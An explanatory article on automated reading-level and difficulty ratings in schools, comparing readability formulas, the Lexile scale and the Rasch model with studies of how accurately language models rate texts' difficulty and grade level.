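# Automated reading-level and difficulty ratings in education, and the risks of using language models as graders

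## What difficulty means and how students are matched to material

An automated difficulty rating is a software estimate of how hard a text or question will be for a group of students. Schools and learning programs use these ratings to choose what each student reads or practises. For decades, the ratings have come from readability formulas, which estimate reading level from countable features such as sentence length and word length. Language models, the text-generating programs behind chatbots, now produce them too, often inside the same product that writes the passage or marks the answers. A reading level is a position on a scale, such as the US school grades or the Lexile measure, a commercial scale that covers both texts and readers. Foreign-language teachers mostly use the six levels of the Common European Framework of Reference (CEFR), which run from A1 to C2.

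Suppose a teacher asks such a program for a grade 5 science passage about ecosystems for one student. The program needs an estimate of how hard each passage in its library is, an estimate of the student's level, usually from a reading test, and a rule that joins the two, such as "offer passages at the student's own grade". The outcome is a placement, the decision about which material, group or course a student gets. It is a misplacement if correct ratings of the passages and the student would have led to a different passage.

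The rule for matching texts to grades warrants as much scrutiny as the ratings, because it can change while the ratings stay the same. *Appendix A* (2010) of the Common Core State Standards, the school standards that most US states adopted, prints two sets of Lexile ranges. The older range for grades 4–5 is 645 to 845. MetaMetrics, the company behind the Lexile scale, raised it to 770 to 980 so that students would be ready for college by the end of high school. A text rated 740 therefore moved from the grades 4–5 band to the grades 2–3 band without any change to the text.

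### Reader, task and background knowledge

Difficulty, unlike a rating of it, shows only in how students perform, which depends only partly on the words on the page. A reading study group convened by the research organisation RAND defined comprehension, in RAND's *Developing an R&D Program to Improve Reading Comprehension*, as having three elements: the reader, the text and the activity of reading.

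Tenaha O'Reilly, Zuowei Wang and John Sabatini of the test maker Educational Testing Service examined data from 3,534 US high-school students who took a test of their knowledge of ecosystems and then read several texts on the subject. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *A Lack of Background Knowledge Can Hinder Reading Comprehension*, comprehension rose with knowledge only among students who scored above about 59% on the knowledge test. Below that point, the two had no noticeable relation. The students were teenagers and the study was correlational, so 59% can't be treated as a threshold for a ten-year-old. The result still illustrates a problem for teachers, which is that two students with the same reading score may not find the same passage equally hard. Amendum, Conradi and Hiebert (2017), in *Does Text Complexity Matter in the Elementary Grades*, give the similar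 example of a fourth-grade text on the solar system, which is far less complex for a child who already knows about planets.

Studies suggest that knowing about a topic can partly make up for weak reading. The best-known evidence is a 1988 experiment by Recht and Leslie, described on the blog Shanahan on Literacy, in which seventh and eighth graders read about a baseball game. Their knowledge of baseball mattered more to their comprehension than their reading ability did. An article in the education magazine Tes warns against relying heavily on this experiment because it has apparently never been directly replicated. *The Role of Background Knowledge in Reading Comprehension* (Smith, Snow and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 23 studies of primary-age children and reached a weaker conclusion, that knowledge compensates "somewhat" for poor reading skills.

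A reader's knowledge of the topic can even reverse which of two texts is harder. *Identifying Text-Task-Reader Interactions Related to Item and Block Difficulty* (Valencia, Wixson and colleagues, 2017) describes a 1996 experiment in which McNamara and colleagues compared more coherent texts, which spell out how their ideas connect, with less coherent ones. Readers who knew little about the topic did better with the more coherent texts, while those who knew a lot benefited from the less coherent ones, apparently because they had to work out the connections themselves. One difficulty rating per text therefore cannot be correct for both groups.

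Difficulty also depends on what students are asked to do with a text. In *Processing of expository and narrative texts by low- and high-comprehending children*, children answered about 90% of literal questions correctly but only about 66% of inference questions on the same texts. If the teacher's software asks "Which animal eats the frog?" after the ecosystem passage, the task is easier than if it asks what would happen to the pond without frogs.

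Valencia and colleagues looked for the combined effect in the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), a test that the US government gives to national samples of students. They compared students' results on 13 sets of questions from the 2009 reading test, each about one text, with two automated ratings of the texts, Lexile and TextEvaluator. The two ratings correlated significantly with each other, but neither correlated significantly with how hard the questions were for students. With only four or five sets per grade, they could easily have missed a real relation, and their report cites a larger comparison in which six rating systems accounted for 36% to 65% of the variation in comprehension. Text ratings therefore carry some information about difficulty but leave out a good deal, even when two of them agree.

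### What a rating can be checked against

Researchers can only call a rating wrong if they have a better one to compare it with. They use four kinds of measurement or judgement as reference ratings to check the software, and a program can do well against one kind and badly against another.

Student performance is the closest measure of difficulty, since it records who answered what correctly. But comprehension of a text can be measured only by asking readers something, so, as *Eye Tracking Based Cognitive Evaluation of Automatic Readability Assessment Methods* (2025) points out, the scores depend on the questions as well as the text. The same paper cites studies of adults reading their first language in which large differences in reading ease produced almost no difference in comprehension scores. Readers can find a text slow and tiring and still score well. Performance data from one group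 of students also may not apply to a younger class or to learners of English.

Expert judgement is cheaper and accounts for things that tests and formulas miss. Learning Commons' *Student-facing Text* dataset, for example, holds scores that literacy specialists gave to school texts using a published rubric. *Readability Reconsidered* (Belem, Glenn and colleagues, 2025) examined the reasons people gave for 90 judgements of whether an explanation suited elementary school, high school or graduate readers. People cited wording most often, but also the topic itself, such as a concept that students first meet in undergraduate chemistry. An expert can therefore assign texts to levels as well as rank them by difficulty. These judgements are still predictions about students, though, and researchers have seldom measured how well the judges agree. Where they did, agreement was low, according to the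 eye-tracking paper.

Pairwise comparison is a simpler task for judges, who only have to pick the easier of two texts. In *A large-scaled corpus for assessing text readability*, Crossley, Heintz and colleagues (2022) collected 111,347 such choices from 1,116 teachers and turned them into scores for the 4,724 excerpts of the CLEAR corpus. They used the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance that a judge finds text A easier than text B depends only on the gap between the two texts' scores. Adding ten to every score would leave every gap the same, so the method can recover the order of the texts and the distances between them, but no number of comparisons can establish which excerpt suits grade 5. Crossley and colleagues state that their scores have no grade scale. No students read the excerpts for the study. When the researchers split the choices at random into two halves and scored each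 half separately, the two sets of scores correlated at 0.63. The usual correction for halving the data puts the reliability of the full set at about 0.77, which is respectable, but even a flawless rating would not match these scores perfectly.

The last kind is the grade at which a publisher or curriculum uses a text. These labels are free to collect and available in very large quantities. ScienceQA, one of the datasets that Belem and colleagues used, has about 21,000 questions from school curricula, each with a grade. The grade shows when someone intended the material to be taught, which may not depend on how hard it is to read. A curriculum may put food webs in grade 5 because cells come in grade 6, whatever the sentences are like. Testing a readability formula against these grades can also be circular. Crossley and colleagues note that most educational texts get their levels from readability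 formulas, so a formula may match the publisher's grade because a formula was used to set it.

### The Rasch model and field testing

For an item, meaning a single test or practice question, performance data allow something more exact. The Rasch model puts students and items on one scale and gives the chance of a correct answer as

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−(ability − difficulty)))

where exp is the exponential function. When ability equals difficulty, P is one half. *Representing Visual Evidence for Item Difficulty Prediction* (2026) supplies realistic values: its items, which students had already answered, ran in difficulty from about −2.91 to 1.96. Take a student whose ability is 0.

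- On the easiest item the gap is 0 − (−2.91) = 2.91, and P = 1 / (1 + exp(−2.91)), or about 0.95.
- On the hardest the gap is 0 − 1.96 = −1.96, and P = 1 / (1 + exp(1.96)), or about 0.12.

The formula has no term for background knowledge. Two students of equal ability get the same predicted chance of correctly answering a question about ponds, even if only one of them has ever seen a pond.

In practice, the test maker estimates difficulties by finding the values that best explain a record of right and wrong answers. Precise estimates require many answers. The items in the 2026 paper had a median of 2,155 responses each, and the average standard error of their difficulties was 0.061. With a class of thirty, the standard error would be about 0.37 at best, so a student who appears to have an even chance of answering an item correctly might actually have one chance in three, or two in three.

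New items have no record of student answers. *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) calls this the cold start problem. An adaptive program, which picks each question to suit the student, cannot properly use a question until enough students have answered it. The established remedy is field testing, or giving new items to real students before the items count. For NAEP, a new item first went to about 500 students, or at least 1,500 in reading and mathematics at grades 4 and 8, according to a 2011 description in *NAEP Pre-Tests* from NCES, the government's education statistics centre. Where a second round followed, about 2,000 students took each block of items. One purpose was to learn whether an item was harder or easier than its writers had intended, which suggests that experienced item writers misjudge difficulty too.

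All this costs money and time. The National Academies (2022), which advise the US government on science, put the cost of piloting a NAEP item at roughly $36,500 on average, though they also call this much higher than other tests' costs. Wang, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Really Understand Item Difficulty Levels?*, report that reviewing newly tested items may take several months or even a year. These costs and delays are manageable for a national test but not for a practice app that generates new questions every day. *Aligning LLM-Simulated and Human Examinees for Psychometric Calibration* (2026) lists personalised learning and online courses among the settings where the burden is greatest. This is the main commercial reason for wanting to rate difficulty without testing questions on students.

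### Order and level

After choosing a reference rating, researchers still have to decide what counts as a match. Rank correlation, a number from −1 to 1, measures how similarly two sets of ratings order the same items. Exact agreement is the share of ratings that equal the reference. Signed error is the average amount by which ratings are too high or too low. In the invented example below, two programs rate five science texts, and all the ratings are grade levels.

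| Text | Reference | Program A | Program B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pond food chains | 3 | 5 | 4 |
| Soil and decay | 4 | 6 | 3 |
| Forest ecosystems | 5 | 7 | 5 |
| Ocean currents | 6 | 8 | 7 |
| The carbon cycle | 7 | 9 | 6 |
| *Rank correlation* | | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| *Exact agreement* | | 0 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| *Signed error* | | +2 | 0 |

Program A has a perfect rank correlation but assigns every text to the wrong grade. A teacher who asks it for a grade 5 passage gets the one on pond food chains, which belongs in grade 3. Program B has no signed error because its mistakes cancel, but it is right about only one text in five. Li and colleagues chose Spearman's rank correlation, the most common version, partly because it ignores systematic shifts like Program A's. That is sensible for comparing models across tests with different scales, but a school placing students also needs to know whether the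 assigned grades are correct.

Correct order is enough for some tasks. A teacher who wants to arrange five texts from easiest to hardest, or to pick the easier of two, could use Program A as it is. Subtracting two from every rating would also correct its levels, but finding that number requires reference ratings that give actual levels, not just an order. A single subtraction won't work if the error differs between easy and hard texts. This happens under range compression, where easy and hard texts are rated as more alike than they are. The order can still be perfect, but easy texts are rated too high and hard ones too low.

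Placement needs the passage's level because it compares that level with an estimate of the student's ability. In the Rasch model, only the difference between ability and difficulty matters, so the match would still hold if the same faulty scale rated both the student and the passage two grades too high. A scale that covers both readers and texts has this advantage, at least in principle. The teacher's program may lack it, because if the student's grade 5 comes from a reading test and the passage's grade 5 comes from a language model, the two errors need not be equal.

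### How a language model produces a rating

A language model writes its reply by repeatedly predicting what text is likely to come next, and it produces a difficulty rating the same way. Li and colleagues gave each model the question, any passage or answer options, and the correct answer, and asked how difficult the item was. A separate step then converted the reply into a number. In some runs they also told the model to play a weak, average or strong student. Wang and colleagues tried adding three or nine example items with known difficulty levels to the request. Without such examples, the model has only the item, the instructions and what it learned in training to go on, with no answers from new students.

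A score can look more precise than it is. Belem and colleagues had Meta's Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct rate texts from 0 to 100. On the ScienceQA material, 81% of its scores were one of just three values. A teacher who saw one of those scores beside a single passage could not tell that most of the library had received one of the same three.

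## Readability formulas and the Lexile scale

A readability formula is far simpler than a language model, and anyone who has the equation can check the result by hand. But the few counts it uses leave out a great deal. Most formulas would give the ecosystem passage the same reading level if someone shuffled its sentences.

### Flesch-Kincaid and Dale-Chall

The Flesch-Kincaid formula, which Microsoft Word has built in, gives a US grade level:

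grade = 0.39 × (words / sentences) + 11.8 × (syllables / words) − 15.59

Schools widely use the Flesch-Kincaid grade-level formula, which comes from the US Navy. Kincaid, Fishburne and colleagues developed it in *Derivation of New Readability Formulas* (1975) because they wanted training manuals that enlisted personnel could understand. They took 18 passages from the manuals, on subjects such as welding, rope and saluting, and deleted every fifth word. Then they had 531 enlisted personnel fill in the blanks, which is called a cloze test. The same people took a standard reading test, which gave each of them a grade level. A passage counted as grade 9, for example, if half of the people reading at grade 9 filled in at least 35% of its blanks correctly. The researchers then looked for the weights on sentence length and syllables per word that best reproduced the 18 passages' grades.

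Kincaid and colleagues write that readability formulas are accurate only to within one grade level, but their new formula did worse than that. It came within one grade of the measured level for only five of the 18 passages, and it missed by about two grades on average. It gave the passage on when to salute a score of 9.3, when the measured level was 5.8, and the passage on rope a score of 11.8, when the measured level was 16.1. Scoring an easy passage too high and a hard one too low is an example of range compression.

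The choice of readers also affected the result. The new formula gave scores one to one and a half grade levels lower than its predecessor, and Kincaid and colleagues thought this was because Navy personnel already knew the vocabulary of Navy manuals. They presented the formula as specific to Navy use. A teacher who applies it to a passage about ponds assumes that the same weights hold for ten-year-olds reading about an unfamiliar subject.

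An example shows how the formula behaves. "Because the river had flooded, the farmers moved their cattle to higher ground" has 13 words and 19 syllables. Suppose an editor drops "because" and makes two sentences: "The river had flooded. The farmers moved their cattle to higher ground." That leaves 12 words and 17 syllables.

- As one sentence: 0.39 × 13 + 11.8 × (19/13) − 15.59 = 5.07 + 17.25 − 15.59, or about 6.7.
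- As two sentences: 0.39 × 6 + 11.8 × (17/12) − 15.59 = 2.34 + 16.72 − 15.59, or about 3.5.

The score falls by more than three grades, about 2.7 of which come from the shorter sentences. But readers of the second version have to work out why the farmers moved the cattle, which the first version stated. One sentence is too little text for a reliable score (the Navy passages averaged 170 words), but making the same kind of change throughout a passage would produce a similar drop.

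Syllables are also a crude guide to how hard a word is. The 1948 Dale-Chall formula instead uses a list of about 3,000 words familiar to most US fourth-graders. It combines the share of words not on the list with the average sentence length. Dale-Chall treats "grandmother", which is on the list, as easier than "silt", which is not. Flesch-Kincaid ranks them the other way round because "grandmother" has three syllables and "silt" has one.

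### The Lexile scale

Lexile text measures rest on the same two ideas. According to MetaMetrics' *Lexile Reading and Text Measures*, the software rates texts aimed at grade 2 and above using sentence length and word frequency, or how often a word appears in a large collection of published writing. For beginning readers' texts, it uses nine variables, including how much the wording repeats and how hard the words are to sound out.

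MetaMetrics has published only part of the equation. Cunningham, Hiebert and Mesmer (2018), in *Investigating the validity of two widely used quantitative text tools*, give it as follows:

text difficulty = 9.82 × log(average sentence length) − 2.15 × (average log word frequency) + an unpublished constant

Lexile measure = 180 × (text difficulty + 3.3) + 200

Longer sentences raise the Lexile measure, and more common words lower it. Because the formula uses the logarithm of sentence length, going from 5 to 10 words per sentence adds as much as going from 10 to 20. The text difficulty in the first line is in Rasch model units, each of which equals 180 Lexile points.

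To set the weights, the developers summarised each of 400 passages in one sentence, removed a word from the summary and offered four choices for the blank. About 3,000 students in grades 2 to 12 answered these items. The developers discarded 138 items that did not fit and used the Rasch difficulties of the other 262, so each passage's difficulty rests on a single multiple-choice question.

Readers get a Lexile measure by taking a reading test. MetaMetrics uses a bank of more than 10,000 test items to build tests and to link other companies' tests to the Lexile scale. A student's score converts to a measure such as 700L, which a teacher can compare directly with a book's.

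MetaMetrics chose 75% comprehension as its target for matching readers to texts. According to its *Introductory Guide for Partners Lexile Measures Overview*, a student at 1000L should comprehend 75% of a text at 1000L. The Rasch model gives only a 50% chance of success when ability equals difficulty, and a 75% chance requires ability to exceed difficulty by about 1.1. The higher target is meant to let students follow the text without frustration while still meeting new words and sentence structures. MetaMetrics recommends texts from 100L below the student's measure to 50L above it, so a 700L reader would choose from books between 600L and 750L.

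The 75% forecast is for an average case and doesn't account for what the student knows about the topic or what the teacher asks. The shared scale also cancels only errors that affect readers and texts alike. If a book with short sentences and difficult ideas is rated 100L too low, the student's measure doesn't correct for that error.

### What Coh-Metrix adds

None of these equations measures how a text's sentences connect. Coh-Metrix, a program from the University of Memphis, was designed to measure this and other properties. *Measures of Text Difficulty* (Nelson, Perfetti and colleagues, 2012) describes a version that reports five scores: how story-like a text is, how simple its syntax is, how concrete its words are, and two kinds of cohesion. Referential cohesion is high when sentences share main words and ideas. Deep cohesion depends on connectives such as "because" and "therefore", which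 show how events are related.

The river example has less deep cohesion after the editor removes "because". The two new sentences also share no nouns or verbs, so only their order connects them in the text. Flesch-Kincaid still gives the edited version a lower grade level.

Nelson and colleagues found no reliable relation between student performance and deep cohesion, a measure based on connectives, in three sets of passages. The harder passages did have more complex syntax and less referential cohesion, and they were less story-like. In a collection of state test passages, connectives were even slightly more common in the upper grades. One explanation they offer is that professionally written passages rarely lack enough connectives for the effect to show. The 1996 experiment by McNamara and colleagues found that coherence helped readers who knew little about the topic. That experiment is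 better evidence about the effect of deleting a "because", since comparing finished passages mixes the effect of connectives with the effects of other differences between the passages.

### How well formulas predict difficulty

The most careful test of Flesch-Kincaid and Lexile against students' comprehension uses cloze (fill-in-the-blank) results that John Bormuth published in 1969 for 330 school and college passages of about 110 words each. Some 2,600 students in grades 4 to 12 took the tests, and Bormuth made five versions of each passage so that every word was a blank in one of them. Cloze has an advantage over ordinary comprehension questions because nobody writes the questions, so nobody can make them easier for one passage than another.

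Cunningham and colleagues ran both tools on the 330 passages. Flesch-Kincaid grades correlated with the students' average scores at 0.76 and Lexile measures at 0.70 (omitting the minus sign, since harder passages have lower cloze scores). These correlations are substantial, but they depend on the wide range of the passages, from first-grade readers to university textbooks. Within a single three-grade band, such as grades 4–6, and excluding university texts, the correlations fell to 0.42–0.54 for Flesch-Kincaid and 0.26–0.51 for Lexile. In grades 7–9, Lexile accounted for only 7% of the variation in difficulty.

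They also used each tool to predict which of the five bands a passage came from. Flesch-Kincaid was right for 41% of passages and Lexile for 37%, and most of the errors put a passage too low. This imbalance probably comes partly from how the researchers rounded predictions to whole bands, because the predictions came from a regression, in which errors in the two directions cancel out.

Nelson and colleagues compared a wider range of commercial tools on several collections of texts. The table gives rank correlations for four of them. ATOS, the rating behind the Accelerated Reader programme, uses word and sentence measures much as Lexile does. Pearson's Reading Maturity and Educational Testing Service's SourceRater (later renamed TextEvaluator) also use features such as cohesion and syntax.

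| Texts and reference rating | Lexile | ATOS | Reading Maturity | SourceRater |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common Core example texts, experts' grade bands | 0.50 | 0.59 | 0.69 | 0.76 |
| State test passages, grade of the test | 0.59 | 0.66 | 0.79 | not given |
| State test passages, grades 3–5 only | 0.28 | 0.36 | 0.37 | not given |
| Stanford Achievement Test, student performance | 0.70 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.80 |
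| Gates-MacGinitie test, student performance | 0.74 | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.81 |
| MetaMetrics practice passages, student performance | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.88 | not given |

The figure of 0.95 for Lexile looks like an outlier. It is high because the passages came from MetaMetrics' own practice platform, which gives students texts near their Lexile level and generates the questions by computer, and because each passage's difficulty is calculated starting from its Lexile measure. Educational Testing Service declined to supply SourceRater scores for this set of passages because the sampling did not meet its standards. The results of the two independent tests, 0.70 and 0.74, are close to what Cunningham and colleagues found on Bormuth's passages.

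The simpler tools predicted expert judgement less well than student performance, especially for fiction. On the Common Core example texts, Lexile's correlation with the experts' bands was 0.56 for informational texts and 0.30 for narratives. Experts may put a novel in grade 8 because of its themes, even if a fourth-grader could read every sentence. The broader tools matched the experts more closely, but on the state test passages for grades 3–5, even Reading Maturity's correlation was only 0.37.

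Tests on newer material give similar or worse results. Belem and colleagues compared several formulas with teachers' judgements of 1,000 excerpts from the CLEAR corpus. Flesch-Kincaid and Dale-Chall both reached about 0.37 on Kendall's tau, a rank correlation that is usually lower than Spearman's. A tau of 0.37 means that the formula and the teachers' scores agree on the order of roughly 68 out of 100 pairs of texts, compared with 50 by guessing. Counting the difficult words in each excerpt did slightly better, at 0.40, and language models did better still.

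Cachola, Khashabi and Dredze (2025), in *Evaluating the Evaluators*, compared readability formulas with readers' ratings of how easy 60 summaries of scientific papers were to read. Flesch-Kincaid's ordinary correlation with the ratings was only 0.16, against 0.37 for Dale-Chall. One summary explained "acute respiratory distress syndrome" as "a very serious lung disease". Readers rated the summary about 4 out of 5 for ease, while most formulas put it at college level or above. The formulas counted the long words but could not account for the explanation. The summaries were written for the general public, so the result may not apply to school texts.

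Cunningham and colleagues conclude that Flesch-Kincaid and Lexile may not be valid enough for their present uses in schools, while Nelson and colleagues say the tools performed reasonably well. They disagree more about what schools want from the numbers than about the numbers themselves. A correlation of 0.7 across all grades is enough to separate most third-grade texts from most ninth-grade ones, which may be what a teacher with a large unsorted library needs. But it is weak evidence for letting a fifth-grader read a 740L book and not an 800L one.

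Formulas have advantages for the rougher job. They cost almost nothing to run, and the same program always gives the same text the same score. Two programs can still disagree if they count syllables or sentence endings differently. Headings, lists and poetry also cause trouble, so MetaMetrics asks users to remove headings and incomplete sentences first. But when a formula gives an odd result, a teacher can usually find out why. Anyone reading the passage on saluting could see that long words and sentences had produced the score of 9.3, and could decide to ignore it. Lexile is less open because its full equation is not public. MetaMetrics also announced an updated text analyser for June 2026, and all the results above come from earlier versions.

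### Predicting difficulty and guiding revision

A readability formula can predict a text's difficulty without measuring what causes it. Writers tend to use long sentences and rare words when they have complicated things to explain, so in ordinary texts these features correlate with difficulty. The correlation may no longer hold once an editor shortens sentences to reach a target score, because splitting sentences lowers the score whether or not the editor has explained the idea better.

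Kincaid and colleagues noted in 1975 that a formula that includes sentence length is fairly easy to game by cutting sentences in two, and that word length is much harder to manipulate mechanically. They kept sentence length anyway because it made the predictions for Navy passages clearly more accurate.

Writers had reason to try to lower their scores, since the US Air Force already required the narrative parts of the technical orders for its C-5A aircraft to score no higher than grade 10 on a related formula. Such revision can help readers. Earlier Air Force studies had found that personnel understood technical material better when it was written at an eighth-grade level, and a writer who replaces jargon, explains terms and untangles sentences will probably lower the score along the way. But a lower score doesn't prove that the text has become easier. In the river example, the revision may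 have made the text harder for the editor's intended readers, who don't know enough about floods and cattle to supply the missing reason.

*Eye Tracking Based Cognitive Evaluation of Automatic Readability Assessment Methods* tests this more directly than most studies. The researchers recorded the eye movements of 638 adults, 278 of whom had learned English as a second language, as they read news articles from the *Guardian*. Each of the 162 paragraphs had an original version and one simplified by experienced language teachers. Each participant saw only one version of a paragraph, and about 106 people read each version. The researchers measured how long readers looked at each word, how many words they skipped and how often they jumped back.

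Simplification cut reading time by an average of about 12 milliseconds per word for native speakers and 32 for non-native speakers. Some paragraphs improved much more than others, and a good difficulty rating should fall most where reading ease improved most. The researchers therefore correlated the change in rating between the two versions of each text with the change in reading ease.

Most of the correlations were low, and many were not statistically significant, both for the traditional formulas and for six language models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Lexile and TextEvaluator did especially badly. The best predictor overall was surprisal, a measure of how improbable each word is given the words before it, which the researchers calculated with a small language model. Even average word length did at least as well as the best rating method in most comparisons.

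All the readers were adults and all the texts were news, so the study can't show how well a formula tracks changes in ease for a ten-year-old reading science. It also measured reading ease, not comprehension. Most of the formulas did better when the researchers compared different texts without pairing each with its simplified version. The formulas seem to pick up differences in topic as well as in writing style, which helps explain why they can be useful for choosing texts but misleading for editing them. A teacher choosing between a passage on ponds and one on the carbon cycle can benefit from this, but an editor simplifying the carbon cycle passage can't, because the topic stays the same.

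## Language models rating the reading level of a text

Language models can take account of features that no readability formula measures, such as whether a passage explains its technical terms. Cachola and colleagues tested five freely downloadable models on the 60 science summaries that Flesch-Kincaid had rated so poorly. All five models' ratings correlated more strongly with readers' ratings (0.45 to 0.56) than the best formula's did (0.37). These correlations are probably slightly inflated, because the researchers tried three prompts (written requests to the model) and these results come from the best one. Belem and colleagues found a similar result on five collections of texts. Their three ways of prompting a language model had the three best average ranks of all the methods they compared, although none was best on every collection.

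These comparisons concern only the order in which a model puts texts. The evidence that models assign the right grade is much weaker.

### From prompt to number

In an early test, reported in *Measuring and Modifying the Readability of English Texts with GPT-4*, Trott and Rivière (2024) told two OpenAI models, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o mini, to act as an experienced teacher and rate how easy each excerpt in the CLEAR corpus was to read, on a scale from 1 to 100. Each request contained one excerpt and no rated examples, and the reply was limited to little more than a number. The ratings correlated with the teachers' scores at 0.76 for GPT-4 Turbo and 0.74 for GPT-4o mini.

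Both figures are higher than the 0.63 correlation between two random halves of the teachers' choices. That doesn't mean the models judged the texts better than teachers do, because Trott and Rivière compared the models with scores from all the choices, which are less noisy than scores from half of them. If the full set has a reliability of about 0.77, perfect ratings would correlate with it at about 0.88, the square root of 0.77. So the models did well but had room to improve. Trott and Rivière wrote that they did not mean their results to suggest that schools could or should use such ratings yet.

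A score of 62 out of 100 also has no fixed meaning, since nothing in the prompt ties it to a grade or a type of reader. For texts that people had rated on the CEFR scale, Grossman and Chen (2026), in *Zero-shot Large Language Models for Automatic Readability Assessment*, instead asked the model for a number from 1 to 6 and defined each one. Level 1 is for readers who take in very short texts "a single phrase at a time", and level 4 is for those who read "with a large degree of independence". The model gives the number, then its confidence from 1 to 9, then an explanation. Because it writes these in order, the explanation can't influence the number. Grossman and Chen did not check whether the explanations were sound, and a teacher shouldn't read one as a record of how the model arrived at its rating.

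They also changed how the number itself is read off. Before it writes a number, a language model gives every candidate a probability, and normally only the most probable one appears in the reply. Grossman and Chen instead multiplied each candidate number by its probability and added up the results, which gives the expected value. Here is an invented example with two passages on the six-point CEFR scale:

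| Passage | Probability of 3 | Probability of 4 | Probability of 5 | Usual reply | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pond food chains | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.05 | 4 | 3.65 |
| Forest ecosystems | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 4 | 4.20 |

For the first passage, the expected value is 3 × 0.40 + 4 × 0.55 + 5 × 0.05 = 3.65. The usual reply would put both passages at level 4, but the expected value is below 4 for the first passage and above 4 for the second.

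This change improved the results on all 14 of the collections that Grossman and Chen tested, by 0.059 on average. It helped most where the task was to find the easier of two texts. In one such collection, the texts are sentences that often differ by only a word or two, and the usual replies were right only 32% of the time. This is worse than tossing a coin because a tie counted as a wrong answer. Using expected values raised the figure by 23 percentage points. But the method requires access to the probabilities, which a teacher typing a question into a chatbot doesn't see, and someone still has to decide whether a score of 3.65 means B1 or B2.

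### Mixing a model with a formula

Grossman and Chen's full method, called LAURAE, combines a language model's score with that of a readability formula:

LAURAE score = c × (standardised model score) + (1 − c) × (standardised formula score)

The weight c is the model's stated confidence divided by ten, so a confidence of 8 gives the model's score a weight of 80%. The method standardises each score by subtracting the average for the whole collection of texts and dividing by the standard deviation, which puts the two scores on a common scale. The formula is meant to help when the model has little text to judge, as with a single short sentence.

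The stated confidence hardly varied, averaging 7.96 with a standard deviation of 0.42, so LAURAE is close to a fixed mix of four parts model to one part formula. Using one average confidence for a whole collection changed the results by less than 0.001. The confidence did carry some information, since the ratings with the highest confidence correlated better with the reference ratings than those with the lowest, by about 0.17 on average. But when Grossman and Chen stretched the confidence scores to span 0 to 1, the mixture did worse than the model alone.

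They tested ten open models, all released by the end of 2024, and then used the best one for English (Llama 3.1 70B) and the best one for other languages (Aya Expanse 32B). The table shows some of the results. "Plain prompting" means a request like Trott and Rivière's, without level definitions or expected values.

| Collection | LAURAE | Plain prompting | Best formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLEAR (English excerpts) | 0.735 | 0.725 | 0.517 |
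| Cambridge (texts from English exams) | 0.860 | 0.888 | 0.702 |
| ReadMe, French sentences | 0.750 | 0.469 | 0.739 |
| ReadMe, Russian sentences | 0.803 | 0.393 | 0.639 |
| Greek language textbooks | 0.430 | 0.427 | 0.162 |
| Greek history textbooks | 0.572 | 0.520 | 0.373 |
| Vikidia, English (which of two articles is easier) | 0.900 | 0.827 | 0.860 |
| *Average of all 14 collections* | 0.740 | 0.595 | 0.599 |

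The averages in the last row mix two measures. Each average combines eleven correlations, for which guessing would give about 0, with three shares of correct choices between two texts, for which guessing would give 0.5. On the correlations alone, the averages are 0.72 for LAURAE, 0.58 for plain prompting and 0.55 for the best formula. "Best formula" means the one that performed best on each collection, which a school could not know in advance. Choosing the formula this way helps LAURAE as well as the formulas, since LAURAE uses the same one.

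The last row shows plain prompting and the best formula doing about equally well overall, but plain prompting does better in English and slightly worse in other languages. On the five English collections with correlations, plain prompting averages 0.72 and the best formula 0.59. On the six in other languages, plain prompting averages 0.47 and the best formula 0.52. Most of LAURAE's advantage therefore comes from outside English, and much of that comes from the level definitions in the prompt. The definitions raised the correlation by 0.34 for Russian and 0.21 for French, but lowered it slightly for two of the three English collections where Grossman and Chen tried them. On CLEAR, the model also did slightly better without the formula.

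The correlations are weakest for the two sets of Greek textbooks, the only collections in which the reference rating is a school grade. Grossman and Chen could not tell whether this was because the models were trained on too little Greek or because textbooks are hard to rate in any language.

LAURAE also can't assign a grade level, because its score gives a text's position relative to the rest of the collection. The same pond passage would score higher in a library of picture books than in a library of encyclopedias. Grossman and Chen state that they measured correlation and did not test whether a model is right when it calls a text fifth-grade or A2.

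### Whether the grade is right

Yu and Wang (2025) tested this in *Assessing Grade Levels of Texts via Local Search over Fine-Tuned LLMs*. They collected 1,654 works from the digital library of the education non-profit CommonLit, which labels each work with a grade from 3 to 12. The works span 33 genres, including informational texts, poems, speeches and fables. They trained their programs on 80% of the works and tested them on the rest.

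| Method | Exact grade | Within one grade |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, given a few examples | 43.8% | 84.2% |
| GPT-4o with extra training on these works | 45.1% | 86.1% |
| Earlier leading method | 50.2% | 88.9% |
| Yu and Wang's method | 65.4% | 92.0% |

Out of 100 works, GPT-4o with a few examples gave about 44 the right grade, missed by one grade on about 40, and missed by two or more on about 16. The earlier leading method, which combines a trained language model with 255 measured features of the text, had looked far better on the two collections used to develop it, but one has only five broad levels and the other contains only news.

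In Yu and Wang's own method, one trained model identifies a text's genre and another proposes a grade. A third then compares the text with ten works of that genre group and grade. If the text is harder than more than 60% of them, the program moves up a grade and compares again. If it is harder than fewer than 40%, the program moves down. It stops when the share is between 40% and 60%. The comparisons seem to be the useful part, since a version that ignored genre was almost as accurate, at 65.2%.

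But the accuracy did not carry over to other material. When Yu and Wang applied the program to WeeBit, a collection with five age levels, it chose the right level for only 47% of texts. The same method trained on WeeBit reached 93%. The program evidently learns, in part, how one publisher assigns its levels. That can't be worked out from the text alone, so a more capable model wouldn't necessarily assign the same levels as the publisher. A school that wants ratings to match its own reading scheme would have to supply examples from that scheme and check the results on other texts from it.

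### CEFR levels

CEFR levels have published definitions, but models don't apply them reliably. *UniversalCEFR* (Imperial, Barayan and colleagues, 2025) assembled 505,807 texts in 13 languages with CEFR labels from people. The researchers scored programs by weighted F1, a measure from 0 to 100 that combines how often a program's labels are correct with what share of the texts at each level it finds. The best prompted model, Google's Gemma 3 with 12 billion parameters, scored 43.2. XLM-R, an older and much smaller model that the researchers trained on the labelled texts, scored 62.8. Always choosing the most common level would have scored 19.3.

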